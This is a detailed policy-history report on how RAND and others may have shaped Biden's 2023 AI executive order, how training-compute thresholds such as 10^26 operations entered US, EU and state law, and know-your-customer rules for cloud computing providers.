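Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means little more than "touches on". Section 4 covers five of the six subjects but omits the safe harbour. The independent review, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, became a duty for companies to report their own tests. Developers had to describe their security but not meet any standard. Only the duty to report large clusters survived as a direct legal requirement in roughly the form Alstott proposed.

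Even there the numbers differ. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the order's threshold corresponds to

10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 chips

or ten times Alstott's example. Counting the chip's faster operations on shorter numbers would lower the figure, though not to 10,000. Whoever set the cluster threshold did not simply copy it from the testimony. The 10^26 threshold for models, by contrast, is identical in both documents, and it is the closest match between them.

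None of the six ideas was new in September 2023. In a March hearing, Matheny had described AI companies as frequently outside the country's national security frameworks (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). In April, he warned another committee about models stolen from the United States (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Alstott notes in a footnote that his testimony builds on Matheny's.

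Others had similar ideas. In his opening statement at Alstott's hearing, Senator Mitt Romney listed proposals he had already heard, including expert trials of new models before release and tracking where powerful chips go (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Another witness, CSET's director Dewey Murdick, thought that screening DNA sequences was probably a higher priority than worrying about chatbots that give advice on pathogens. The order itself tells officials to draw on existing government guidance on gene synthesis.

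### Whether the testimony could have been a cause

Alstott testified 41 days before Biden signed the order. The White House had said in July that it was developing one, so the testimony can't have prompted it. The testimony could have prompted a late change, such as adding the 10^26 figure. But if Alstott was already sending drafts to the White House, as Politico reported, he had a more direct way to influence the order, and the testimony is better read as evidence of what he was recommending in private.

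Alstott had circulated text privately before. In April 2023, he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

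There are therefore at least three possible explanations for the match between the testimony and the order. Alstott may have given the White House the same proposals earlier. He may have seen a draft of the order and adjusted his testimony to fit it. Or he and the officials may have taken the same ideas from a wider discussion among specialists. Comparing the two finished documents can't show which explanation is right, but a dated draft could. Most of the Biden White House's papers are closed to freedom of information requests until January 2030, though agencies such as the Commerce Department could release their copies sooner.

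Alstott's answers to senators also help explain why his boldest proposal is missing from the order. When Romney asked who should be responsible for safeguards, Alstott replied that no part of government had clear authority to deal with an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people. He suggested an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department or the Department of Energy, and left the choice to Congress. Creating a body that could block a release required legislation, so the president probably could not have done it by executive order, even if he had accepted all of RAND's advice.

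### Other sources of the order

Some kind of order was coming even without RAND. Klare (2023), in *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety*, presents the order as a response to growing public anxiety after the release of ChatGPT and similar programs. The White House also had its own AI staff, including Ben Buchanan, who had worked for Matheny at CSET. Pirate Wires, a technology publication critical of Biden's caution, still credits his White House with an enormous amount of work on AI, including an earlier blueprint for an AI bill of rights and persuading leading companies to let it test their models.

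Part of section 4.2 matches a different document more closely than it matches Alstott's testimony. In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased weights. Their list of dangers to test for included:

1. lower barriers to making biological and similar weapons
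2. the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
3. the use of tools and control of physical systems
4. self-replication

The order's interim list of tests for companies to report covers nearly the same four subjects as the commitments, in the same sequence. Alstott's testimony does not mention self-replication or tool use. This is quite good evidence that someone drafting the order worked from the commitments, though White House staff had also negotiated those and may have written the list themselves.

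The order's main addition was a legal requirement. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies that had promised to test their models report the results. Alstott's testimony does not mention the Act. If RAND's private drafts proposed using it, RAND had more influence than any comparison with the testimony can show. If White House lawyers thought of it, RAND may have contributed mainly to the details of what companies had to report.

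The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Section 4 of the order requires NIST to write a companion guide for generative AI and other agencies to work the framework into their guidance for critical infrastructure. These passages extend an existing government programme, so they can be explained without RAND's influence.

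RAND matters still less outside section 4. The order's separate sections on workers, consumers, and equity and civil rights reflect a different set of concerns. Witnesses at a U.S. Senate (2023) hearing that March represented both sets. Matheny testified alongside Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the blueprint for an AI bill of rights. Venkatasubramanian later became one of the sharpest critics of RAND's main AI funder.

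RAND probably influenced section 4, since its spokesperson acknowledged that it made early recommendations and the order uses the same 10^26 figure as Alstott. The parts it most likely influenced are the details of the reporting duty, particularly on model security, and the gene synthesis provisions. Without RAND, Biden would almost certainly still have signed an order that year, and it would probably have required much of the same information from companies.

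### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

Politico reported in October that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. *RAND Corporation* (2023), a page from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists a further $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny put that money into a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

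The October gift can hardly have paid for drafts RAND had already written, although its date looks suspicious. The April grant is a more plausible cause, but Alstott was circulating his licensing plan that same month, so he probably held his views before the money could have affected them. Hiday said the grants had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. The grants may still have mattered by giving RAND more staff and time for a subject its chief executive already cared about.

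Critics also suspected a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it was "misguided" to think that its funders or grantees had financial motives. He argued that rules for the largest models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

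Raji's argument is stronger against licensing than against the order, which does not require licences. According to Alstott, the 10^26 threshold was several times larger than any AI system built before, so a small company would have had nothing to report. Not all the companies wanted licensing, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

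The dispute also concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government and think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By October 2023 Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows, including staff for the three senators leading Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. Others worked at RAND, CSET, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write rules affecting companies with ties to their funder.

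Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, direct fellows to particular congressional offices, or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot and Levine also pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, pay for congressional fellows.

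The fellowships are weak evidence of outside influence on Executive Order 14110. Most of the fellows Politico cites as having influence over policy worked in Congress, which did not write the order. Some fellows worked in departments that would have seen drafts, but Politico does not link any of them to a specific clause.

*Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture also indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Fortune (2023) covered the dispute over the fellows alongside ordinary corporate lobbying, on which Apple was spending 44% more than in 2021.

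### What Cruz asked for

Cruz began in June 2024 by investigating who was carrying out the order. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he noted that agencies claimed to have completed every task the order had set so far after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs. He asked four of them for records of staff borrowed from outside groups. Three months later, he sent RAND a letter about who had written the order.

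In that letter, dated 13 September 2024, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked or advised on the order, of recent recruits from the federal government, and of staff paid by other organisations. A third request covered federal money for work on AI or misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) describes five requests in all, including one for a list of meetings. Complete answers would have supplied much of the missing evidence about RAND's influence.

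Cruz's letter added little. His account of the drafting cites Politico, so it isn't a second source. He spends much of the letter accusing RAND of helping the administration censor social media and treating section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the tests to be reported under that section cover weapons, hacking and self-replication. He also lists Matheny as a member of Anthropic's trust, which is doubtful because VentureBeat had reported nine months earlier, in December 2023, that his term would end that month.

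As the committee's senior minority-party member, Cruz could not compel RAND to reply. He became chairman in January 2025, but no answer from RAND appears to be public. In 2026, the Washington Examiner asked RAND for a comment from Matheny for an article on his White House hiring, and reported getting no reply.

### What outlived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty. Commerce had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report every quarter, but had not finalized it. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

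Some of the work done under the order survived, especially the provisions on gene synthesis. NIST's guide to generative AI remained available, and state legislation used the 10^26 figure. In May 2025 Trump told his science office to revise or replace the gene synthesis screening framework. Two months later, his AI Action Plan proposed that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. Alstott had recommended both kinds of screening, but biosecurity specialists had done so long before him.

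In 2026 the administration turned its attention back to the most powerful models. That May, Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of its tasks are similar to those in Biden's order. The new order asks companies to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, and it sets up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities. Third Way (2026), a centrist think tank, complained the same day that presidents had built up and torn down safeguards for these models several times since 2023.

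These two measures resemble the parts of Alstott's testimony that Biden's order had left out: the review before release and the shared pool of safety problems. But participation in the review is voluntary, and the new order is mainly about cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which goes further than anything in section 4 of Biden's order. By then officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities, and had reason to want a review without Alstott's three-year-old testimony.

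## How training compute became a legal threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers had used it for years to compare models and to study how they improve with scale. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order made it a legal threshold by requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union, California and New York have since written similar numbers into law. Think tanks and university centres made much of the case for these thresholds, but they published a good part of it after governments had chosen their first numbers.

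### Estimating a model's compute

For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. OpenAI researchers popularised the formula in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors change predictably with its size, training data and compute.

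Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well short of 10^26.

The alternative is to count chips and hours. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice they would take longer, because chips in a large cluster spend some time waiting for data.

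There is no standard method, and according to WSGR Data Advisor, the EU's guidelines let developers choose between the two methods. Heim and Koessler don't think the details matter much, since the compute used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, an error of 20% equals less than two months of growth.

Fortune (2023) and ABC News, in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described the training thresholds as operations per second, which confuses the total number of operations with the computer's speed. Only the separate threshold for computing clusters in Biden's order measured speed. A cluster at that threshold, running at its full 10^20 operations per second, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

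### Proposals published before the order

Estimates of training compute came before the proposals for thresholds. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, later built a public database with estimates for hundreds of models. This work was descriptive, but it let anyone proposing a threshold check which models it would cover. Heim and Koessler based their charts on Epoch's data, and a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report on AI trends also relies on Epoch's analysis.

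RAND's Jason Matheny was early to propose a legal use for such numbers. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, models with more than 100 billion parameters, and training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations". He gave a House committee the same list on 22 June in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), except that the figure for training runs was now 10^26 operations.

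The two figures may be the same threshold in different units. If a bit operation is an operation multiplied by the length of the numbers involved, as in the 2022 chip rule, then for 8-bit numbers:

10^26 × 8 = 8 × 10^26, or roughly 10^27 bit operations

This testimony considerably strengthens the case that RAND influenced the order. Months before Biden signed it, Matheny had publicly suggested both the number and the Act, which Jeff Alstott did not mention in his later testimony. The Act was an unusual choice for software, so the match is stronger evidence of influence than a shared worry about stolen models would be. But White House lawyers looking for a power to demand information from companies had few other laws to choose from. The order also departed from Matheny's other two numbers, setting a much higher threshold for clusters and a lower one for parameters.

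Matheny gave no reason for choosing 10^26. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller argument that July, setting out how governments might regulate models that could endanger public safety. Its 24 listed authors came from think tanks, universities, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted a definition that a regulator could apply before training began, when nobody can test the model's capabilities.

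One option in their appendix is to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". They note that such a rule is simple and objective, that a developer can tell in advance whether it applies, and that anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply. Its drawback is that algorithms improve each year, so developers can train more capable models without crossing the threshold. They suggest that regulators could use a formula to lower the threshold over time, or could instead cover any model likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. They had no "definite recommendation" among these options.

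The version of the paper containing this passage is dated 7 November 2023, a week after Biden signed the order, so it cannot prove on its own that the example came first. But Matheny had used the number in his June testimony, so it was already in circulation before the order. He may have got it from the same circle of specialists, since a draft of the paper was discussed at a workshop and people from across the field gave comments.

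### Why 10^26?

The best evidence of the White House's reasoning is a second-hand account from Paul Scharre of CNAS, who attended a briefing on the order and described it to TIME (2023). He said an official explained that the threshold would not cover current models but would probably cover the next generation.

That account fits the estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 training operations that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists for OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

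10^26 / (2.2 × 10^25) ≈ 4.5

At fourfold growth a year, that is a little over a year's progress. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary. It was arbitrary as a measure of danger, because nobody had a model of that size to test, but it was a sensible way to exempt existing models and cover their successors. This also weakens the match with Matheny's figure as evidence of influence, because anyone who wanted a round number just above GPT-4's training compute would have arrived at 10^26. No public document names the person who chose it.

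The origin of the order's lower threshold, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, is even less clear. It appears in neither Matheny's nor Alstott's testimony. Biological models are much smaller than language models, so a separate threshold made sense, but Heim and Koessler mention one existing model that researchers estimated was already above it.

Probably no model publicly released while the order was in force exceeded the main threshold. Heim and Koessler knew of none officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 exceeded it, but that model came out in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty also covered planned training, so companies may have had something to report before the revocation.

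### Why the EU chose a lower number

European negotiators were settling their own definition in the autumn of 2023. In November, the European Parliament's two lead members drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Under the deal reached in December, a model was presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission said this captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The EU threshold was therefore meant to cover existing models, unlike the White House threshold, which was set just above them.

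Philipp Hacker (2023), a German law professor, thought the number was too high. In a statement the day after the deal, he counted only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it, and cited a study by The Future Society, a think tank. Three months later, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) complained that it was too low. He wrote that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

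Clark's prediction has held up better. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Hacker's count was reasonable for December 2023, but at fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would have become about 25 times larger by April 2026.

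The Commission has also had to decide how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", a label that brings lighter duties than "systemic-risk". Its July 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, up from 10^22 in a draft (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). According to Pinsent Masons, the draft would have given a company that modified a systemic-risk model the original developer's duties if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office knew of no modification that large.

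### How the states copied the number

California took its threshold from the order. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the March 2024 version of the bill covered models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's own wording. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also repeats the order's odd phrase "transitively connected by data center networking", which is too distinctive to be a coincidence. Whatever influence the think tanks had on California's threshold therefore came at least partly through the order.

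| Law | Training operations | Further test | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Matheny had proposed 10^26; the choice is undocumented |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Commission can add models; developers can contest | Set to catch the leading models of 2023 |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | The order |
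| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | SB 1047 and the order |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 2027) | 10^26 | $100 million in compute costs as first passed; $500 million in revenue as amended | The earlier American texts |

Legislators later added a cost test to SB 1047. To be covered, a model would have had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so as computing became cheaper, developers could have gone further past 10^26 before reaching $100 million. The revenue tests in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead exempt small companies from the most extensive duties, however large their models are.

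*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10^26 as an emerging standard. That description is fair for American law, but specialists who design international agreements don't agree on a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10^24 to 10^27, and those for licensing or monitoring go as low as 10^22.

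### Hooker's criticism and the "first filter" defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds in July 2024. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists her as an author, but notes that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. ABC News quotes her as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics to judge risk.

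Hooker's main point was that the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed a year later. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives Falcon's training compute as 3.8 × 10^24. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23

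The better model used less than a fifth of the compute. A threshold between the two would have caught the wrong one.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that better algorithms weaken it, though they expect this to happen gradually. They reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold. They think a threshold should be an "initial filter" that picks out models for reporting and testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare it to the EU's law on online platforms, which requires risk assessments from services with at least 45 million monthly users without assuming that every large platform is harmful. Compute suits this role because developers can estimate it before training and cloud providers can check it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute the same limited role.

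Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper defended thresholds that already existed. A longer paper by Girish Sastry and colleagues, published in February 2024, argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable and quantifiable and has a concentrated supply chain. Both papers came out too late to have supplied the numbers in the order or the EU's December 2023 deal. However, Heim and Sastry had commented on *Frontier AI Regulation*, so they were part of the discussion before the order.

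The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A developer whose harmless model is caught has to do some reporting and testing, and in the EU it can submit evidence that the model poses no systemic risk. The argument is a much weaker answer to Hooker's own example, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models on other grounds. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered models of similar performance, but SB 53 has no equivalent provision.

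Some of the political criticism was weaker. None of these thresholds by itself bans models above it, but the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, defended the number as a way to exempt models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told ABC News that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have".

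Another worry was that companies would design models to stay just under the threshold. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists raised it with TIME within days of the order, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* repeats it. Heim and Koessler reply that cutting a model's compute will generally make it less capable, and so less risky. Their argument was more convincing when nearly all of a model's compute went into one large training run.

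### Reinforcement learning and inference

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from its data, because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeated them too often to keep measuring. The advice soon became outdated as companies began to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful answers. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for this stage as for pre-training, so counting only pre-training would miss about half the total.

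The lawmakers' approach suits current training methods better. The EU AI Act's recitals count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning. But outsiders now find it harder to estimate total training compute. The 6ND formula assumes that a model learns from every token it processes, but during reinforcement learning a model may generate many attempts and learn from only some of them. Companies rarely publish these numbers.

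More training compute no longer reliably means a better model, even at a single company. In September 2025 Epoch concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had got better returns from giving a smaller model further training than from doing another very large pre-training run. OpenAI has disclosed neither figure, so the comparison rests on estimates, and Epoch expected compute to grow again with the next generation. GPT-5 still almost certainly used more than 10^25 operations, which puts it above the EU's threshold.

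Inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question, is a larger gap. A model can often do better without further training by reasoning for longer or by producing several answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to inference. It suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a model using more inference might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise require 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also keep a capable model under the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects compute to quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

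Testing models directly would avoid much of this. Trump's June 2026 order relies on a government benchmark of what models can do. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this is a sturdier basis for review than the one in Biden's order. But a benchmark can be run only once a model exists, and *Frontier AI Regulation* chose compute because regulators might need to act earlier.

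LawAI, a legal research institute, still prefers compute thresholds to tests based on developer size, if governments can update the thresholds quickly. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. In California, SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

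## Identity checks on cloud computing customers

A compute threshold works only if somebody can tell who is about to cross it. Many developers train their models on rented chips, so the companies that rent them out are an obvious place to check. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which governments first imposed on banks, require a business to establish who its customers are and sometimes what they use its service for. American officials proposed such checks for cloud providers in 2021 to catch hackers, and AI governance researchers proposed them in 2023 to keep track of the most powerful models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined the two proposals, but the rule meant to carry them out seems never to have gone beyond a draft. In November 2026 BIS imposed a different kind of check, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

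### An order against hackers

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (White House, 2021), which does not mention AI, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them for an attack and moving to new ones before investigators could obtain any records. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) called this a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

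Executive Order 13984 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule for American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. Providers would have to verify the identity of every foreign account holder and keep records of the customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email and telephone number, along with the IP addresses used for each login. Commerce could exempt providers with good security practices, and could order providers to limit or refuse accounts from a country or person with a record of abuse.

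Biden chose not to revoke the order, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Biden's Latest Cyber EO Bolsters Work Underway*. But Commerce first asked for preliminary comments in September 2021, after the deadline for a full proposal, and did not publish a draft for more than two years after that.

### The scheme from AI governance

AI researchers' main proposal was *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Lennart Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, and Janet Egan was at Harvard's Kennedy School.

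Under the proposed scheme, the government would set a threshold of compute high enough to exempt developers not working on frontier models, and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. The government would need enough expertise to design the scheme with the industry, run it and enforce it. It would also have to get other countries to adopt similar rules, since customers could otherwise rent chips abroad.

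A provider can apply such a threshold without seeing the customer's code, because the bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 of them rented for 90 days, or 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, could perform at most

10^4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 = 7.8 × 10^25 operations

That is just under the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order. A customer who split a training run between two providers would be harder to catch, because neither would see the total.

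American banks have to identify everyone who opens an account, however little they deposit, and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Egan and Heim would exempt most cloud customers from such checks. The 2021 order is closer to the banking model because it covers even free trials, though only for foreigners. Banks also have decades of experience in recognising money laundering. Nobody had much experience in recognising a dangerous training run in 2023, which is a good reason for the government to work out the details with providers.

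Egan and Heim argued that their scheme would allow more precise and flexible control over frontier AI. A cloud provider can cut off a customer during a training run, whereas an exporter can't recall a chip it has sold.

### What the 2023 order took from each

Section 4.2(c) of Biden's order required Commerce to propose a rule within 90 days. Under the rule, American cloud providers would have to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and, under section 4.2(d), verify their foreign customers' identities. The order's 10^26 threshold applied here too until Commerce set its own definition.

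Most of the legal framework comes from the 2021 order, including the definition of cloud services, the provisions on resellers and the use of the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions. The reporting trigger does not come from that order, in which nothing depends on the size of a computation. A compute threshold is, however, the first step in Egan and Heim's scheme.

This makes it likely that AI governance research influenced section 4.2(c), but not that this particular paper did. Egan and Heim published it in the same month Biden signed the order. RAND's Jeff Alstott had recommended similar checks in his September testimony, and Microsoft had called for customer checks in May. Officials could have got the idea from any of these sources, or from earlier drafts of the paper.

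Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the order covered only foreigners, probably because the emergency powers apply only to dealings with a foreign element. This left a large gap, because the 2021 order treats any company organised under American law as a US person. On its wording, a foreign developer could avoid the check by renting through an American subsidiary.

### The January 2024 proposal

BIS published its draft rule on 29 January 2024, 91 days after Biden signed the 2023 order. Commerce had missed the 2021 order's deadline by two and a half years but met the new one almost to the day, so the AI provisions probably revived the older cybersecurity scheme.

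The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers to run a "customer identification program" for foreign customers and ensure their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would have had to certify these programmes every year, and Commerce could have assessed their compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*.

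| | Who checks or reports | Which customers | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 order | American cloud providers | All foreign account holders | No routine reports; providers keep records |
| Egan and Heim | Compute providers | Those above a compute threshold | Reports on high-risk customers |
| 2023 order, sections 4.2(c) and (d) | American providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign account holders; those training large models | The customer's identity and the training run |
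| 2024 proposal | The same | The same | The same, with details of the run and yearly certification |

The draft required details of each large training run, such as the estimated number of operations and how the customer protected the model's weights. The Commerce Secretary would set the technical definition of a large model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the wording could cover every sufficiently large model, whether or not anyone would use it for hacking.

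The draft provided for both civil and criminal enforcement, as Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* notes. The emergency powers law behind it allows a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

BIS based much of the draft on 21 comments from 2021. Most commenters who discussed identity checks supported them in general, and many wanted providers to keep records across a broad range of services. Some opposed exemptions, which they thought would defeat the order's purpose. Critics of the checks expected substantial costs and feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Some thought the checks would fail because competent hackers would know how to get round them. BIS responded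 by letting providers fit their programmes to their size and risks, and offering exemptions to those with approved security practices.

All these comments were about hackers, since the AI provisions did not yet exist. The objection that criminals would evade the checks is weaker for AI training. A hacker needs one cheap server and a stolen identity, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, and a provider probably already knows a customer that large. The cost objection remains strong, because the draft kept the 2021 order's checks on all foreign customers to find a handful of very large ones.

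Comments on the draft closed on 29 April 2024, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to cover AI training. Commerce could still have completed the basic identity checks under Trump's own 2021 order, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration took a different approach to foreign access with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), 18 allies could buy without limit, while arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country had a default allocation of 790 million units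 of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates the same way as the processing score in its 2022 chip rule. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the allocation equalled roughly 50,000 H100s.

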